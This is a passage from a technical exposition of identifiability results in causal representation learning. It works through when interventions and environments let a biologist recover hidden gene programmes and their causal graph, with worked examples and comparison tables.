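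2. Now vary z2 and keep z1 fixed. The left side stays constant, so the right side must too. The ratio on the right strictly rises or falls with v1, so v1 can't move. V1 is therefore a function of Z1 alone.
3. In the third equation, the densities of V1 and Z1 now cancel along with their part of J. What remains is q̃2(z2) = p̃2(v2) × |∂v2/∂z2|. For every fixed z1, the function from z2 to v2 must turn the distribution q̃2 into p̃2. Only two smooth invertible functions of one variable do that, one increasing and one decreasing. As z1 varies smoothly, v2 can't jump from one function to the other, so V2 is a function of Z2 alone.

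The learned variables are therefore the true ones up to rescaling. Since V1 and V2 are dependent, Z1 and Z2 are too, so the learned graph must have an arrow between them.

Only the third step uses the fact that the intervention on V2 is perfect. After a soft intervention, the distributions on both sides of the equation could depend on z1, and the function from z2 to v2 could differ for each z1. The intervention would then not rule out V2 + g(V1).

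### If the learned model swaps the targets

Because the biologist doesn't know the targets, she also has to rule out candidates that swap them, so that the experiment on V2 counts as an intervention on Z1 and the experiment on V1 as one on Z2. Dividing by the original data now gives the equation that log r satisfied in the previous section, and a second one:

q̃1(z1)/q1(z1) = p̃2(v2)/p2(v2 | v1)

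q̃2(z2)/q2(z2 | z1) = p̃1(v1)/p1(v1)

The first equation still allows Z1 to mix both true variables, so the earlier argument fails. Von Kügelgen and colleagues describe this as the main difficulty of their proof. The difficulty doesn't arise if the researcher knows the intervention targets.

Their proof uses a long change of variables, but there is a shorter argument. Let r1 and r2 be the density ratios that compare the experiments on V1 and V2 with the original data. The first equation shows that r2 is a function of Z1 alone. In the swapped model, the experiment on V1 is an intervention on Z2, which doesn't cause Z1, so it leaves the distribution of Z1, and therefore of r2, unchanged.

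The genericity condition excludes exactly this. It requires that the distribution of r2 change when the biologist intervenes on V1. Formally, there must be some continuous function φ for which

average of φ(r2) in the original data ≠ average of φ(r2) after the experiment on V1

If there is no arrow between V1 and V2, r2 depends only on V2, so the condition can't hold. It also isn't needed, because swapping two unconnected variables only relabels them.

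The choice φ(r) = r never works, because the average of r2 is 1 in both datasets. The simplest choice that can work is the square. The condition then reads

∫ (p̃1(v1) − p1(v1)) c(v1) dv1 ≠ 0, with c(v1) = ∫ p̃2(v2)² / p2(v2 | v1) dv2

Here c(v1) is the average of r2² among cells with V1 = v1, and the experiment on V1 has to change the overall average of c. In the tanh example of the previous section, where the experiment draws V2 from N(3,1), c(v1) equals exp(D²) with D = 3 − tanh(v1). If a second experiment draws V1 from N(2,1), the average of r2² falls from about 744,000 to about 7,200, so the condition holds by a wide margin. But a small share of cells with low V1 dominates both averages, so the biologist could hardly estimate them from a sample. The logarithm of r2 is also a continuous function of r2, and its averages are much easier to estimate.

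| | Original data | Experiment on V1 | Experiment on V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of log r1 | −2 | 2 | −2 |
| Mean of log r2 | −4.7 | −2.3 | 4.7 |

The biologist can compute this table without an encoder, because a classifier again gives her both ratios. She sees that r2 responds to the experiment on V1 but r1 doesn't respond to the experiment on V2, so she concludes that V1 causes V2.

If the two variables were measured, an experimenter could randomise one and check whether the other responded. When they are hidden, she can run the same test, but she needs a stand-in she can compute for each variable, and she can get it only by intervening on that variable. She therefore needs two experiments instead of one.

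### How demanding is the genericity condition?

Von Kügelgen and colleagues argue that the genericity condition should hold for randomly chosen mechanisms and can fail only if the mechanisms are tuned to each other, by design or by coincidence. The theorem's second condition requires p̃1/p1 to strictly rise or fall with V1, so the experiment shifts the whole distribution of V1 up or down. This changes the average of any quantity that strictly rises or falls with V1. In the tanh example, c strictly falls as V1 rises, so every permitted experiment on V1 satisfies the genericity condition.

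To break the condition, the effect of V1 on r2 has to go up and then down again, or the reverse. Suppose programme 2 responds to how far programme 1 is from some optimal level:

V1 ~ N(−1,1), V2 given V1 ~ N(V1², 1)

The biologist draws V1 from N(1,1) in one experiment and V2 from N(−1,1) in the other. Both ratios are strictly monotone in their targets. But the genericity condition fails, because the distribution of r2 given V1 depends only on V1², which has the same distribution whether V1 is centred on −1 or on 1.

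A spurious representation then exists. Let Z1 = r2. Among cells in the experiment on V1 that have the same r2, let Z2 be the fraction whose V1 is at most v1.

- In the experiment on V1, Z2 is uniform for every value of Z1, and Z1 has the same distribution as in the original data. This is what a perfect intervention on Z2 would produce.
- In the experiment on V2, only the distribution of Z1 changes, because cells that share a value of r2 have the same mix as before. This is what an intervention on Z1 would produce.

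A model with the arrow Z1 → Z2 therefore fits all three datasets. In this model, the experiment on the true effect targets the cause, Z1, and Z1 and Z2 are each a mixture of the two programmes.

If the biologist had drawn V1 from N(1.5,1), the coincidence would have disappeared. With N(1.05,1) it would also have disappeared in principle, but she would have needed many cells to detect the difference. As with faithfulness, near violations are a bigger worry in practice than exact ones.

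Von Kügelgen and colleagues compare the condition with results on measured variables, where observational data usually determine the causal direction if the relationship is nonlinear. Those results also have exceptions, in which the mechanism and the distribution of the cause together satisfy a particular differential equation. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because the popular linear model with normal noise is one of these exceptions, so they can be common in practice even if they are negligible in the space of all models.

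In an experiment, however, the experimenter chooses the new distribution of V1, so she can avoid a coincidence by choosing a different distribution. She can also check the condition by computing r2 from the gene counts. If the distribution of r2 differs between the original data and the other experiment, no swapped solution fits.

### What remains ambiguous when the graph is known?

The theorem covers two variables. To see how the argument extends to more, suppose the biologist already knows that three programmes form the chain V1 → V2 → V3, and knows which programme each experiment targets. Liang and colleagues call this problem causal component analysis. It is harder than ICA but easier than causal representation learning, so any ambiguity that remains with a known graph also remains without one.

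Knowing which variable each experiment targets removes the relabelling ambiguity, because each learned variable gets its label from the experiments on it, but the rescaling ambiguity remains. The table shows which true variables each learned variable can depend on, given the original data and various experiments.

| Experiments on the chain V1 → V2 → V3 | Z1 | Z2 | Z3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One soft intervention on each variable | V1 | V1, V2 | V1, V2, V3 |
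| One perfect intervention on each variable | V1 | V2 | V3 |
| One soft intervention on V1, one on V2, and six sufficiently varied ones on V3 | V1 | V1, V2 | V2, V3 |
| One perfect intervention on V1 and three on V2 and V3 jointly | V1 | V2, V3 | V2, V3 |

The proof for perfect interventions works down the causal order. The ratio for V1 implies that V1 depends on Z1 alone. The ratio for V2 involves only V1 and V2 on one side and Z1 and Z2 on the other, so V2 can't depend on Z3, and the perfect intervention then rules out dependence on Z1 as well. V3 follows in the same way. With soft interventions, this last step fails, so each learned variable can also depend on the ancestors of the true variable it represents, even if the whole graph is known.

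Adding many more soft interventions reduces the ambiguity but does not eliminate it. In the third row, six interventions on V3 remove V1 from Z3, but V2 remains because it is a direct cause of V3.

The last row concerns experiments that change V2 and V3 together. If all of them are perfect, comparing two cancels V1. With two variables, the biologist needs two independent comparisons, and therefore three of these experiments. Even then, she can separate the pair from V1 but not V2 from V3.

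Liang and colleagues prove that if the graph is known to be empty, interventions on d − 1 of the d variables are sufficient and d − 2 are not. Including the original data, this takes d datasets, whereas an earlier theorem on nonlinear ICA required 2d + 1.

Assuming a known graph can be reasonable when the science is mature, but a biologist studying unknown gene programmes will rarely have one. *Multi-Domain Empirical Bayes for Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations* (2026) takes the graph and the intervention targets as inputs and studies how accurately one can estimate the hidden variables from a limited number of noisy samples under linear mixing.

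### More than two variables with unknown targets

With n hidden variables, one experiment on each variable and unknown targets, a learned model can assign the experiments to its variables in n! ways, only one of which matches the truth. Two variables allow one wrong assignment, the swap, while three allow 5, four allow 23 and five allow 119. Some wrong assignments are harmless. For example, if V1 causes both V2 and V3, and V2 and V3 aren't linked, exchanging them is only a relabelling. But each of the others has its own system of equations, and the proof for two variables had to treat the swap separately.

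Von Kügelgen and colleagues avoid the problem by using two different perfect interventions on each variable. The biologist has to know which two datasets share a target, though not what the target is. She can then compare the two experiments with each other instead of with the original data. If i is the shared target and k the learned variable to which she assigns both experiments, this gives

q̃k(zk) / q̃′k(zk) = p̃i(vi) / p̃′i(vi)

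where the prime marks the second experiment. Both interventions are perfect, so neither side involves any causes. In the tanh example, suppose she draws V2 from N(3,1) in one experiment and from N(0,1) in the other. The logarithm of their ratio is 3V2 − 4.5, which doesn't contain V1. By contrast, comparing N(3,1) with the original data gave D × (V2 − (3 + tanh V1)/2), which mixes the two.

Vi is therefore a function of Zk alone, whatever k is. A wrong assignment can then only relabel the variables, so the theorem requires no genericity condition. It doesn't require an original dataset either. To be informative, the two new distributions must have a strictly monotone ratio, as two normal distributions with equal variances and different means do.

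Faithfulness determines the graph. Suppose Vi causes Vj but the learned model lacks the arrow from Vi to Vj. In the experiment that randomises Vi, the learned model then implies that the two are independent given the learned causes of Vj. Rescaling each variable doesn't affect independence, so the true variables would also be conditionally independent, contrary to faithfulness. The biologist may also have more pairs than variables. If she assigns two pairs with the same target to different learned variables, the target would have to depend only on the first variable and also only on the second, which is impossible, so she would discover the duplication.

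Knowing which interventions form pairs is substantial information. Von Kügelgen and colleagues suggest that pairs arise when researchers repeat an experiment with different settings, such as two doses of one drug. Ng and colleagues prove that, for interventions with one target each, knowing which ones share a target is equivalent to knowing the targets up to relabelling. They also note that this knowledge is often unavailable in biology and robotics.

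### Is one experiment per variable enough?

Von Kügelgen and colleagues conjecture that one perfect intervention per variable, rather than a pair, suffices for any n under suitable genericity conditions. They call the main obstacle combinatorial. Later surveys do not report a proof. *Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle* (2024) notes that work on the general nonparametric setting typically assumes a pair of sufficiently different perfect interventions per variable, and Moran and Aragam still list at least two per variable as the requirement.

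Buchholz and colleagues show that one intervention per hidden variable, with unknown targets, is enough to rule out the spurious representations if the hidden variables have linear relations and normal noise. The mixing can be any general nonlinear function. They first give an easy proof that uses two interventions per variable with known targets.

The argument about swapped targets also appears to extend to the general case. Let rj be the ratio that compares the experiment on Vj with the original data, and let Zj be the learned variable that this experiment supposedly targets. In the learned model, rj depends only on Zj and its direct causes, so another experiment can change the distribution of rj only if its supposed target is an ancestor of Zj.

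We now assume, as a genericity condition for each arrow, that if Vi directly causes Vj, then intervening on Vi changes the distribution of rj. Zi must then be an ancestor of Zj whenever Vi directly causes Vj. Any ordering of the variables that puts causes before effects in the learned graph therefore also does so in the true graph. Both models are compatible with the graph that has an arrow from each variable in this ordering to every later one, and they agree on the targets, so Liang and colleagues' theorem for known graphs determines each variable up to rescaling. Faithfulness then determines which of these arrows are in the true graph.

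If this reasoning is sound, the biologist does not need to check the n! − 1 wrong assignments one by one. The number of conditions grows only with the number of arrows, and they could check each condition from the gene counts.

### Two experiments per variable without known pairs

The biologist also doesn't need to know the pairs if she has the original data and two experiments on each variable. She knows that each of two batches contains one perfect intervention on every variable, but not which experiment in the first batch goes with which in the second. This is the main result of *General Identifiability and Achievability for Causal Representation Learning* (Varıcı, Acartürk and colleagues, 2023).

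The two-variable case shows why a wrong pairing fails. Suppose the learner pairs an experiment on V1 with one on V2. At least one learned variable, say Z1, has no causes. For both experiments that the learner assigns to Z1, the ratio of the experimental density to the original density must depend on Z1 alone. But the ratio for the V1 experiment varies only with V1, and the ratio for the V2 experiment varies with V2, so Z1 can't determine both. With more than two variables, the proof applies similar reasoning to a mismatched variable that comes earliest in the causal order.

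Varıcı and colleagues turn this into an algorithm that uses score functions, the slopes of the log density in every direction. The difference between the scores of two datasets is the slope of their log density ratio, so the stretching factor cancels here too. For two experiments with the same target, this slope is nonzero only along the target, so the algorithm looks for an encoder under which each pair differs along a single learned variable. If the pairs are unknown, it tries possible pairings until one has a solution. There are 120 pairings for five variables and 40,320 for eight. The published simulations cover only known pairs.

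The original data also make faithfulness unnecessary. Once the biologist has the variables, she can divide the density of the original data by the density under the experiment on Vj. This ratio depends on exactly Vj and its direct causes, so she can find the arrows without testing for independence. For example, suppose V2 = V1 + U2 and V3 = V2 − V1 + U3. The two routes from V1 to V3 cancel, so V1 and V3 are independent in the original data. The ratio for V3 still depends on V1, because V1 is in the mechanism of V3.

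The table compares the results for unrestricted mixing. All of them use perfect interventions with a single target.

| Result | Interventions per variable | Original data needed? | Known in advance | Further conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Von Kügelgen and colleagues, two variables | One | Yes | Nothing about targets | Genericity, faithfulness |
| Von Kügelgen and colleagues, any number | Two | No | Pairs | Faithfulness |
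| Varıcı and colleagues, any number | Two | Yes | Nothing about targets | None on the graph |
| Varıcı and colleagues, any number | Two | No | Pairs | For the graph: additive noise and a weaker form of faithfulness |
| Liang and colleagues, any number | One | Yes | Graph and targets | None on the graph |

### Which conditions can fail?

The requirement that every ratio be strictly monotone excludes the familiar linear model with Gaussian noise. Let V2 = αV1 + U2, where α ≠ 0 and U2 is standard normal, and let the experiment draw V2 from N(m,1). The slope of log r2 with respect to V2 is m − αV1, which is zero along the line V1 = m/α. The two-variable theorem therefore does not cover this model, although von Kügelgen and colleagues use such models in their main simulations.

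The failure is harmless here. When the learned model has the targets right, the proof uses only the ratio for V1. When it swaps them, r2 would have to be a function of Z1 alone, which is impossible because the contours of r2 cross where V1 = m/α and V2 = m. Liang and colleagues and Varıcı and colleagues state a looser condition that allows the slope to be zero on a set without area, such as a line. A slope that is zero throughout a region is not harmless, as the rotated disc in the previous section showed.

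The theorems assume positive densities. They do not apply to a gene knockout that sets a programme's activity to exactly zero, because the activity then has no density to compare.

The original data are also essential when there is only one experiment per variable. *Linear Causal Representation Learning from Unknown Multi-node Interventions* (2024) proves that without these data, perfect interventions on each of two variables can fail to determine even the graph, although the mixing is linear. For example, take V2 = V1 + U2, with standard normal noise. One experiment draws V1 with variance 2/3, and the other draws V2 with variance 1 while V1 keeps its original variance of 1. A single linear encoder can make the two variables uncorrelated in both datasets, as is always possible with two variables and two datasets.

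| | Variance of V1 + 2V2 | Variance of 2V1 − V2 | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment on V1 | 10 | 5/3 | 0 |
| Experiment on V2 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

If all distributions are normal, a model with no arrow fits both datasets. In this model, one experiment is an intervention on the first combination and the other is an intervention on the second. We can't rule this model out without the original data.

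The mixing can fail to be invertible if genes respond in the same way to different levels of a programme. Suppose the gene counts depend on V1 only through V1². The biologist can then recover the size of V1 but not its sign. If V2 = V1 + U2 and she shifts V1 from N(0,1) to N(2,1), the distribution of |V1| changes, and so does the way V2 depends on |V1|. Her intervention on one variable therefore appears to change two mechanisms, which the theorems don't allow.

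The assumption that each experiment has one target is perhaps the most fragile, because the data may fit it perfectly even when it is false. Suppose two programmes, V1 and V2, are independent standard normal variables. One gene edit raises the mean of both by 1. Another raises the mean of V1 by 1 and lowers the mean of V2 by 1. Let Z1 = V1 + V2 and Z2 = V1 − V2. These are also independent, and the first edit changes only Z1 while the second changes only Z2. A biologist who assumes single targets will therefore mistake Z1 and Z2 for the programmes, because they fit the unedited dataset and both edited ones perfectly.

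## What can be recovered with weaker interventions or stronger assumptions?

The theorems for unrestricted mixing require at least one perfect intervention on every hidden variable, and most require two. A gene knockdown is not a perfect intervention, and a biologist who compares samples from different patients hasn't intervened at all. Biologists can still learn something from both kinds of data if they assume more about the causal model or the mixing function, or if they accept variables that remain partly mixed.

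### Linear relations and normal noise

If the programmes have linear relations and normal noise, one perfect intervention per variable is enough even under unrestricted mixing. The proof by Buchholz and colleagues uses the fact that the logarithm of a normal density is quadratic, so the logarithm of the ratio between two normal densities is quadratic too.

Take the linear example again, with V2 = −V1 + U2. One experiment cuts the variance of V1 to 1/4, and the other draws V2 from N(0,1). The log ratios to the original data are

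log r1 = log 2 − 3V1²/2, log r2 = V1²/2 + V1V2

A candidate (Z1, Z2) must satisfy the same assumptions, so both log ratios must also be quadratic functions of Z1 and Z2. These functions must agree with the quadratics in V for every cell, which rules out most nonlinear relations between Z and V.

The contours of log r2 cross at V1 = V2 = 0, so the experiment on V2 cannot be an intervention on a variable without causes in any candidate. This excludes the independent solution in all its nonlinear versions, as well as candidates that swap the cause and the effect.

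If the candidate has the targets right, log r1 is a quadratic function of Z1 alone, aZ1² + bZ1 + c. This must equal log 2 − 3V1²/2, so Z1 must be a multiple of V1. The equation for log r2 then contains only one unknown function, Z2, and completing the square shows that Z2 is also linear. With more variables, the proof repeats this step down the causal order, using the fact that a continuous function that takes every real value, and whose square is a quadratic function of V, must be linear. For example, Z1² cannot equal V1² + V2², because Z1 would then be zero only at the origin. Any two other points can be joined by a path that avoids the origin, so by continuity Z1 would have the same sign at both. But a normal variable with mean zero takes both signs.

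Once Z is a linear function of V, the problem reduces to linear mixing, and the theorem of Squires and colleagues identifies the variables up to order and scale.

The proof requires normal noise as well as linear relations. Buchholz and colleagues show this with two independent variables, each uniform between −1 and 1, and two experiments that each widen the range of one variable to between −3 and 3. A candidate with an arrow, Z2 = Z1 + U2, fits all three datasets. For cells with V2 between −1 and 1, which include all cells in the original data and in the experiment on V1, the encoder returns V1 and V1 + V2. In the experiment on V2, the cells fill a rectangle evenly, and the encoder turns the middle third of it into a slanted band of the same area. It can then spread the outer cells evenly over the rest of the rectangle, so the cells still fill the rectangle evenly, as the candidate predicts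 for a perfect intervention on Z2. So even with a perfect intervention on each variable, the biologist can find an arrow that does not exist.

The normality assumption restricts what the data can look like, but the biologist can test it. Buchholz and colleagues defend it by pointing out that a flexible f can turn normal variables into complex data such as images. That is true of a single dataset, but f has to be the same in all of them. With one hidden variable, the original data determine f up to a reflection. Under the model, an experiment can then only shift or rescale the hidden variable, so most pairs of datasets would contradict the model.

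Experiments that hold a variable constant can leave the hidden variables unidentified. Suppose V1 and V2 are independent standard normal variables, and two do-interventions set V1 = 0 and V2 = 0. The interventional data then lie on the two axes. An encoder can rearrange the points inside one quadrant without changing their density or moving the points on the axes, so it fits the observational data and both interventional datasets. To recover the hidden variables from gene knockouts, a biologist therefore needs an assumption that rules out such local rearrangements.

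### Polynomial mixing

In *Interventional Causal Representation Learning*, Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues (2022) assume that every observation is a polynomial of known degree in the hidden variables. They assume almost nothing about the hidden variables, whose graph may even contain loops.

If the genes are quadratic functions of one programme V and respond to V and V² in different proportions, the biologist can solve for both as linear combinations of the gene counts. A candidate Z must also generate the genes through a quadratic function, so Z and Z² are linear combinations of the gene counts too. Both are therefore polynomials in V of degree 2 at most. If Z contained a V² term, Z² would contain V⁴, so Z must be a linear function of V plus a constant. The argument works for any number of variables and any degree, and it needs only observational data.

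This assumption excludes the rotation that depends on a cell's distance from the centre, the Darmois construction in general, and V2 + g(V1) for any curved g. In the tanh example it also excludes the independent solution, since V2 − tanh(V1) is not a linear function of V1 and V2. But in the linear example the assumption still allows V1 + V2, and V2 + cV1 for every c. Every graph still fits the original data, because some linear combinations of the variables always have the dependences it requires.

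The biologist now holds V2 constant with a do-intervention, so one learned variable should be constant in the experimental data. Each learned variable has the form aV1 + eV2 + b. Since V1 still varies, a learned variable can be constant only if a = 0, which makes it V2 up to scale and an added constant. The independent solution in the linear example fails because neither of its variables, V1 and V1 + V2, is constant when V2 is. Ahuja and colleagues recover all the hidden variables with one do-intervention on each. The biologist can then treat them as measured and find the graph by ordinary structure learning.

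If the mixing function f is smooth but not polynomial, a researcher needs many do-interventions on each hidden variable, at different values. Each intervention reveals one contour of the variable, and with enough contours she can recover the variable approximately.

Assumptions about the variables' ranges can also replace experiments. Suppose V1 and V2 are dependent, but every combination of values between 0 and 1 occurs. Plotted by V1 and V2, the cells then fill a square. A linear map turns a square into a parallelogram, which has sides parallel to the axes only if the map does not mix the variables. Ahuja and colleagues prove that under polynomial mixing, one observational dataset with such ranges determines every variable up to order, scale and an added constant. A similar argument covers soft interventions that stop the target's range from depending on its causes, but in general these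 separate only groups of variables. The argument doesn't apply to normal variables, whose range is unlimited, and with real data it relies on the few cells at the edges of the distribution.

The assumption also requires the biologist to know the polynomial's degree. If the true degree is 2 and she allows 4, she can replace V2 with V2 + V1² and still generate the genes. The number of genes must be at least the number of terms in the polynomial. For ten programmes, a general polynomial has 3,003 terms at degree 5 and 8,008 at degree 6.

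Zhang, Squires and colleagues (2023), in *Identifiability Guarantees for Causal Disentanglement from Soft Interventions*, make the same kind of assumption and apply their method to cells with 5,000 measured genes. They start with 105 programmes, one for each gene the experimenters targeted. A general quadratic function of 105 variables has 5,670 terms besides the constant, which is more than the number of measured genes, so only linear mixing would satisfy the assumption. With the seven programmes they use for their final graph, the mixing polynomial could have a degree as high as seven.

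### Interventions that change only the noise

A drug that raises the activity of programme 2 by a fixed amount doesn't remove programme 1's influence on it. In the model V2 = tanh(V1) + U2, the drug changes only U2, so the independent solution (V1, U2) still fits, as it does under linear mixing. An experiment on V1 doesn't rule out this solution either.

If every experiment changes only a noise term, the biologist can use the noise terms to define variables that follow any graph. For example, she can define Z2 = U2 and Z1 = 5U2 + U1, which reverses the arrow and gives it a strength of five. An experiment on V1 still changes only the noise of Z1, and an experiment on V2 changes only the noise of Z2. Buchholz and colleagues prove that any graph is possible in this way for linear models with any number of variables.

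Zhang, Squires and colleagues give an example in which cause and effect are swapped. Let V2 = V1 + U2, with standard normal noise, and let one experiment add 1 to V1 and another add 1 to U2. The candidate Z1 = V2 − V1 and Z2 = V2 has the arrow Z1 → Z2, with V1 as the noise of Z2. The experiment on V1, the true cause, is therefore an experiment on Z2, the effect in the candidate. This matters in practice because they model CRISPR activation, which raises the expression of a chosen gene, as this kind of shift.

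An assumption about the mixing can help if the mechanism is nonlinear. Suppose V2 = V1² + U2, and an experiment raises the variance of V1 from 1 to 4. With polynomial mixing, the candidates for the second variable have the form V2 + cV1, up to scale and a constant. The average of V2 + cV1 rises from 1 to 4 for any c, so every candidate shows the response of programme 2.

Zhang, Squires and colleagues turn this into a general condition. An intervention on a variable must change the distribution of its nearest effects, even after any linear combination of variables that the target does not influence is added to them. Under this condition, one soft intervention per variable is enough to determine which variables are ancestors of which. The biologist looks for combinations of genes whose distribution changes in only one experiment. These combinations are the variables without causes, and she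 works from them towards their effects.

A researcher may still miss a direct arrow. If V2 = V1² + U2 and V3 = (V1 + V2)² + U3, and the experiments change only noise variances, she can replace V2 with V1 + V2. V3 then depends on V1 only through this new variable, so the arrow from V1 to V3 disappears. A further condition that rules out such coincidences lets her recover the full graph.

If the causal model is linear with normal noise, curvature can't help, and the interventions have to change how strongly the target depends on its causes. Buchholz and colleagues show that one such soft intervention per variable determines each variable's ancestors, even with unrestricted mixing.

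### Interventions that change the dependence

Suppose the biologist has several different soft interventions on V2, and knows that they share a target. The mechanism is V2 = a × tanh(V1) + U2, with a = 1 in the original data, a = 2 in experiment A and a = 3 in experiment B. Write t for tanh(V1). The log ratios to the original data are

log rA = tV2 − 3t²/2, log rB = 2tV2 − 4t²

If a candidate had no arrow, both ratios would be functions of one learned variable. But log rB − 2 log rA = −t², which depends only on V1, while log rA also depends on V2. The two ratios therefore vary independently, and no single variable can account for both. With one experiment, the biologist could mistake the ratio for a programme, as she did with log r in the tanh example, but the second experiment shows that the target has a cause.

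Jin and Syrgkanis (2023), in *Learning Causal Representations from General Environments*, generalise this to any smooth mixing function and any mechanisms. The soft interventions on each variable must vary enough that the density ratios change independently with the variable and with each of its direct causes, so a variable with more causes needs more experiments. The data then determine the full graph, but each variable only up to mixing with its surrounding parents.

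A surrounding parent of a variable is a direct cause of it that also directly causes all its direct effects. Suppose there are three programmes, where V1 causes V2 and both cause V3, so V1 is a surrounding parent of V2. If the biologist replaces V2 with V2 + V1, V3 still depends on V1 and the new second variable, and the graph stays the same. No soft intervention can reveal the substitution.

In the chain V1 → V2 → V3, by contrast, V1 does not directly cause V3, so it is not a surrounding parent of V2. If the biologist replaced V2 with Z2 = V2 + V1, V3 would depend on both Z2 and V1, so the graph would need a new arrow from V1 to V3. This graph would fit the data, but in every experiment V3 would depend on the two variables only through the difference Z2 − V1. The condition on varied interventions excludes this, so she recovers V2 up to rescaling. She can't do the same for V3, because it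 has no effects and its direct cause V2 therefore counts as a surrounding parent.

Jin and Syrgkanis also prove that this ambiguity is unavoidable. For every model and every set of soft interventions that meets their conditions, there is a candidate that mixes each variable with all its surrounding parents.

To reject V2 + V1 because it still depends on V1, the biologist must know that the intervention is perfect, and she can't learn that from the data. This is true however close to perfect a soft intervention is.

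Zhang, Squires and colleagues prove that a model learned from single soft interventions also predicts the effect of combining interventions with different targets, even though its variables may be mixtures of the true ones. This works because the product rule for density ratios also holds for such interventions, so the biologist can multiply the original density by the two single ratios without an encoder. Accurate predictions for untested combinations are therefore not evidence that a method has found the causal variables. An encoder might still improve the estimates for kinds of cells that are rare in the single experiments.

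### Many environments with unknown changes

Samples from different patients or tissues can differ in several mechanisms at once, and we may not know which ones. In *Causal Representation Learning from Multiple Distributions*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2024) use such data without assuming that anyone intervened. They start from the fact that, when the joint density is smooth and positive, two variables are independent given all the others exactly when the mixed second derivative of the log density with respect to those two variables is zero everywhere.

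To see how this excludes the independent solution, suppose V1 causes V2 and a candidate has variables Z1 and Z2 that are independent in every dataset. Let ℓ be the log density in one dataset minus the log density in a reference dataset. The stretching factor cancels, so ℓ has the same value for a cell whether the biologist computes it from V or from Z. Since Z1 and Z2 are independent in both datasets, the mixed second derivative ∂²ℓ/∂Z1∂Z2 must be zero. By the chain rule, it is a sum of five terms, each a first or second derivative of ℓ with respect to V1 and V2, multiplied by a factor that depends only on the encoder.

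| Derivative of ℓ | Factor from the encoder |
|---|---|
| in V1 | ∂²V1/∂Z1∂Z2 |
| in V2 | ∂²V2/∂Z1∂Z2 |
| twice in V1 | (∂V1/∂Z1)(∂V1/∂Z2) |
| twice in V2 | (∂V2/∂Z1)(∂V2/∂Z2) |
| in V1 and V2 | (∂V1/∂Z1)(∂V2/∂Z2) + (∂V1/∂Z2)(∂V2/∂Z1) |

The derivatives of ℓ differ between datasets, but the encoder is always the same. With five datasets besides the reference, and changes that are varied enough, the sum can be zero for all of them only if all five factors are zero. The third row then implies that V1 responds to at most one of Z1 and Z2, and the fourth row implies the same for V2. They can't both respond to the same one, because the encoder is invertible. But if V1 responds to Z1 and V2 to Z2, the factor in the last row isn't zero, so the independent solution fails.

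For n variables, the method needs 2n + m + 1 datasets, where m is the number of links in an undirected graph. This graph links two variables unless they are independent given all the others. It links each variable to its direct causes and effects, and links any two causes of the same effect. A graph with every possible link always fits, so the biologist has to pick the candidate with the fewest links. Zhang, Xie and colleagues prove that this candidate has the correct undirected graph.

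Under some assumptions, each variable can be recovered up to mixing with its "intimate neighbours". A variable's neighbour is intimate if it is linked to all of that variable's other neighbours. In the chain V1 → V2 → V3, V2 has no intimate neighbours because V1 and V3 aren't linked, so the data determine V2 up to rescaling. V1 and V3 can each mix with V2, their only neighbour.

Ng and colleagues add an assumption about the mechanisms, which lets them recover the direction of the arrows from third derivatives. Let V2 = g(V1) + U2, where U2 is normal with variance σ². The second derivative of the log density in V2 is −1/σ² for every cell. Unless g is a straight line, the second derivative in V1 changes with V2 at the rate g″(V1)/σ². A constant second derivative therefore distinguishes a variable with no effects from a cause with a curved influence. The biologist uses this to find a variable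 with no effects, reads off its direct causes from the undirected graph, sets it aside and repeats the procedure for the rest. A second theorem allows the size of the noise to depend on the causes.

This recovers the full graph and determines each variable up to its surrounding parents. Jin and Syrgkanis found the same ambiguity, but here an environment can change several mechanisms and the biologist doesn't need to know which environments share a target. A 2026 revision of the paper withdraws an earlier claim that its ambiguity was smaller than theirs.

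The table shows which true variables each learned variable can contain.

| True graph | Second derivatives: Z1; Z2; Z3 | Third derivatives: Z1; Z2; Z3 |
|---|---|---|
| V1 → V2 | V1, V2; V1, V2 | V1; V1, V2 |
| V1 → V2 → V3 | V1, V2; V2; V2, V3 | V1; V2; V2, V3 |
| V1 → V3 ← V2 | all; all; all | V1; V2; all |
| V1 → V2, and both cause V3 | all; all; all | V1; V1, V2; all |

Recovering the directed graph requires more datasets. For V1 → V2, Zhang, Xie and colleagues need at least six datasets and Ng and colleagues need eight. The figures are nine and 14 for the chain of three variables, and 30 and 56 for a chain of ten. In comparison, one perfect intervention on each of ten variables, plus the original data, would give 11 datasets.

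The datasets must also differ in enough independent ways. Suppose the biologist has a hundred datasets in which V1 → V2, but only the means and variances of the two normal noise terms change. The differences between the log densities are combinations of four fixed functions, namely V1, V1², V2 − g(V1) and (V2 − g(V1))². The argument above requires five independent changes, and the independent solution fits all hundred datasets. Ng and colleagues note that their conditions also fail if the mechanisms are linear in every environment, because the third derivatives are then zero. Their result therefore does not cover the linear models with normal noise that Buchholz and colleagues study.

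Fewer environments are enough when everything is linear and the noise is not normally distributed. Suppose V2 = aV1 + U2, and the coefficient a differs between two datasets. Linear ICA recovers V1 and V2 − aV1 from each dataset. The combination of genes that gives V1 is the same in both, so V1 has no cause. The other combination changes by a multiple of V1, so V1 causes V2. The biologist can't find a, because replacing V2 with V2 + cV1 and a with a + c fits the data equally well. Jin and Syrgkanis prove that d sufficiently varied environments are enough for d variables in this setting, again up to surrounding parents. Changing many mechanisms at once helps here, because if each environment changed only one, the number of environments needed would grow with the square of d in the worst case.

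### The same cell before and after

Each dataset so far has contained different cells, so the biologist could compare only distributions. Brehmer and colleagues showed in 2022 that she could learn much more from paired observations of the same system before and after an intervention on one unknown variable, provided the noise terms of the other variables stay the same within each pair. According to Ahuja and colleagues, this result allows any smooth invertible mixing function and determines the variables up to relabelling and rescaling.

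In the tanh example, one experiment on V2 could not rule out a spurious model with the independent variables log r and W. If the experiment raises V2 from 1.5 to 3 in a cell with V1 = 0, both log r and W change. The spurious model has no arrows, so an intervention on log r can't affect W. Measuring one such cell before and after the experiment is therefore enough to reject the model, although it fits the distributions from both conditions exactly.

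The biologist can also use pairs to trace the contours of V1 directly, because cells that differ only because of an intervention on V2 have the same V1.

Such data are rare in biology. Zhang, Squires and colleagues point out that sequencing usually destroys the cell, so nobody can measure it again after an intervention. A robot that moves one object at a time in front of a camera could supply pairs, provided nothing in the scene changes for unrelated reasons.

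### Is it the causal assumptions that identify the variables?

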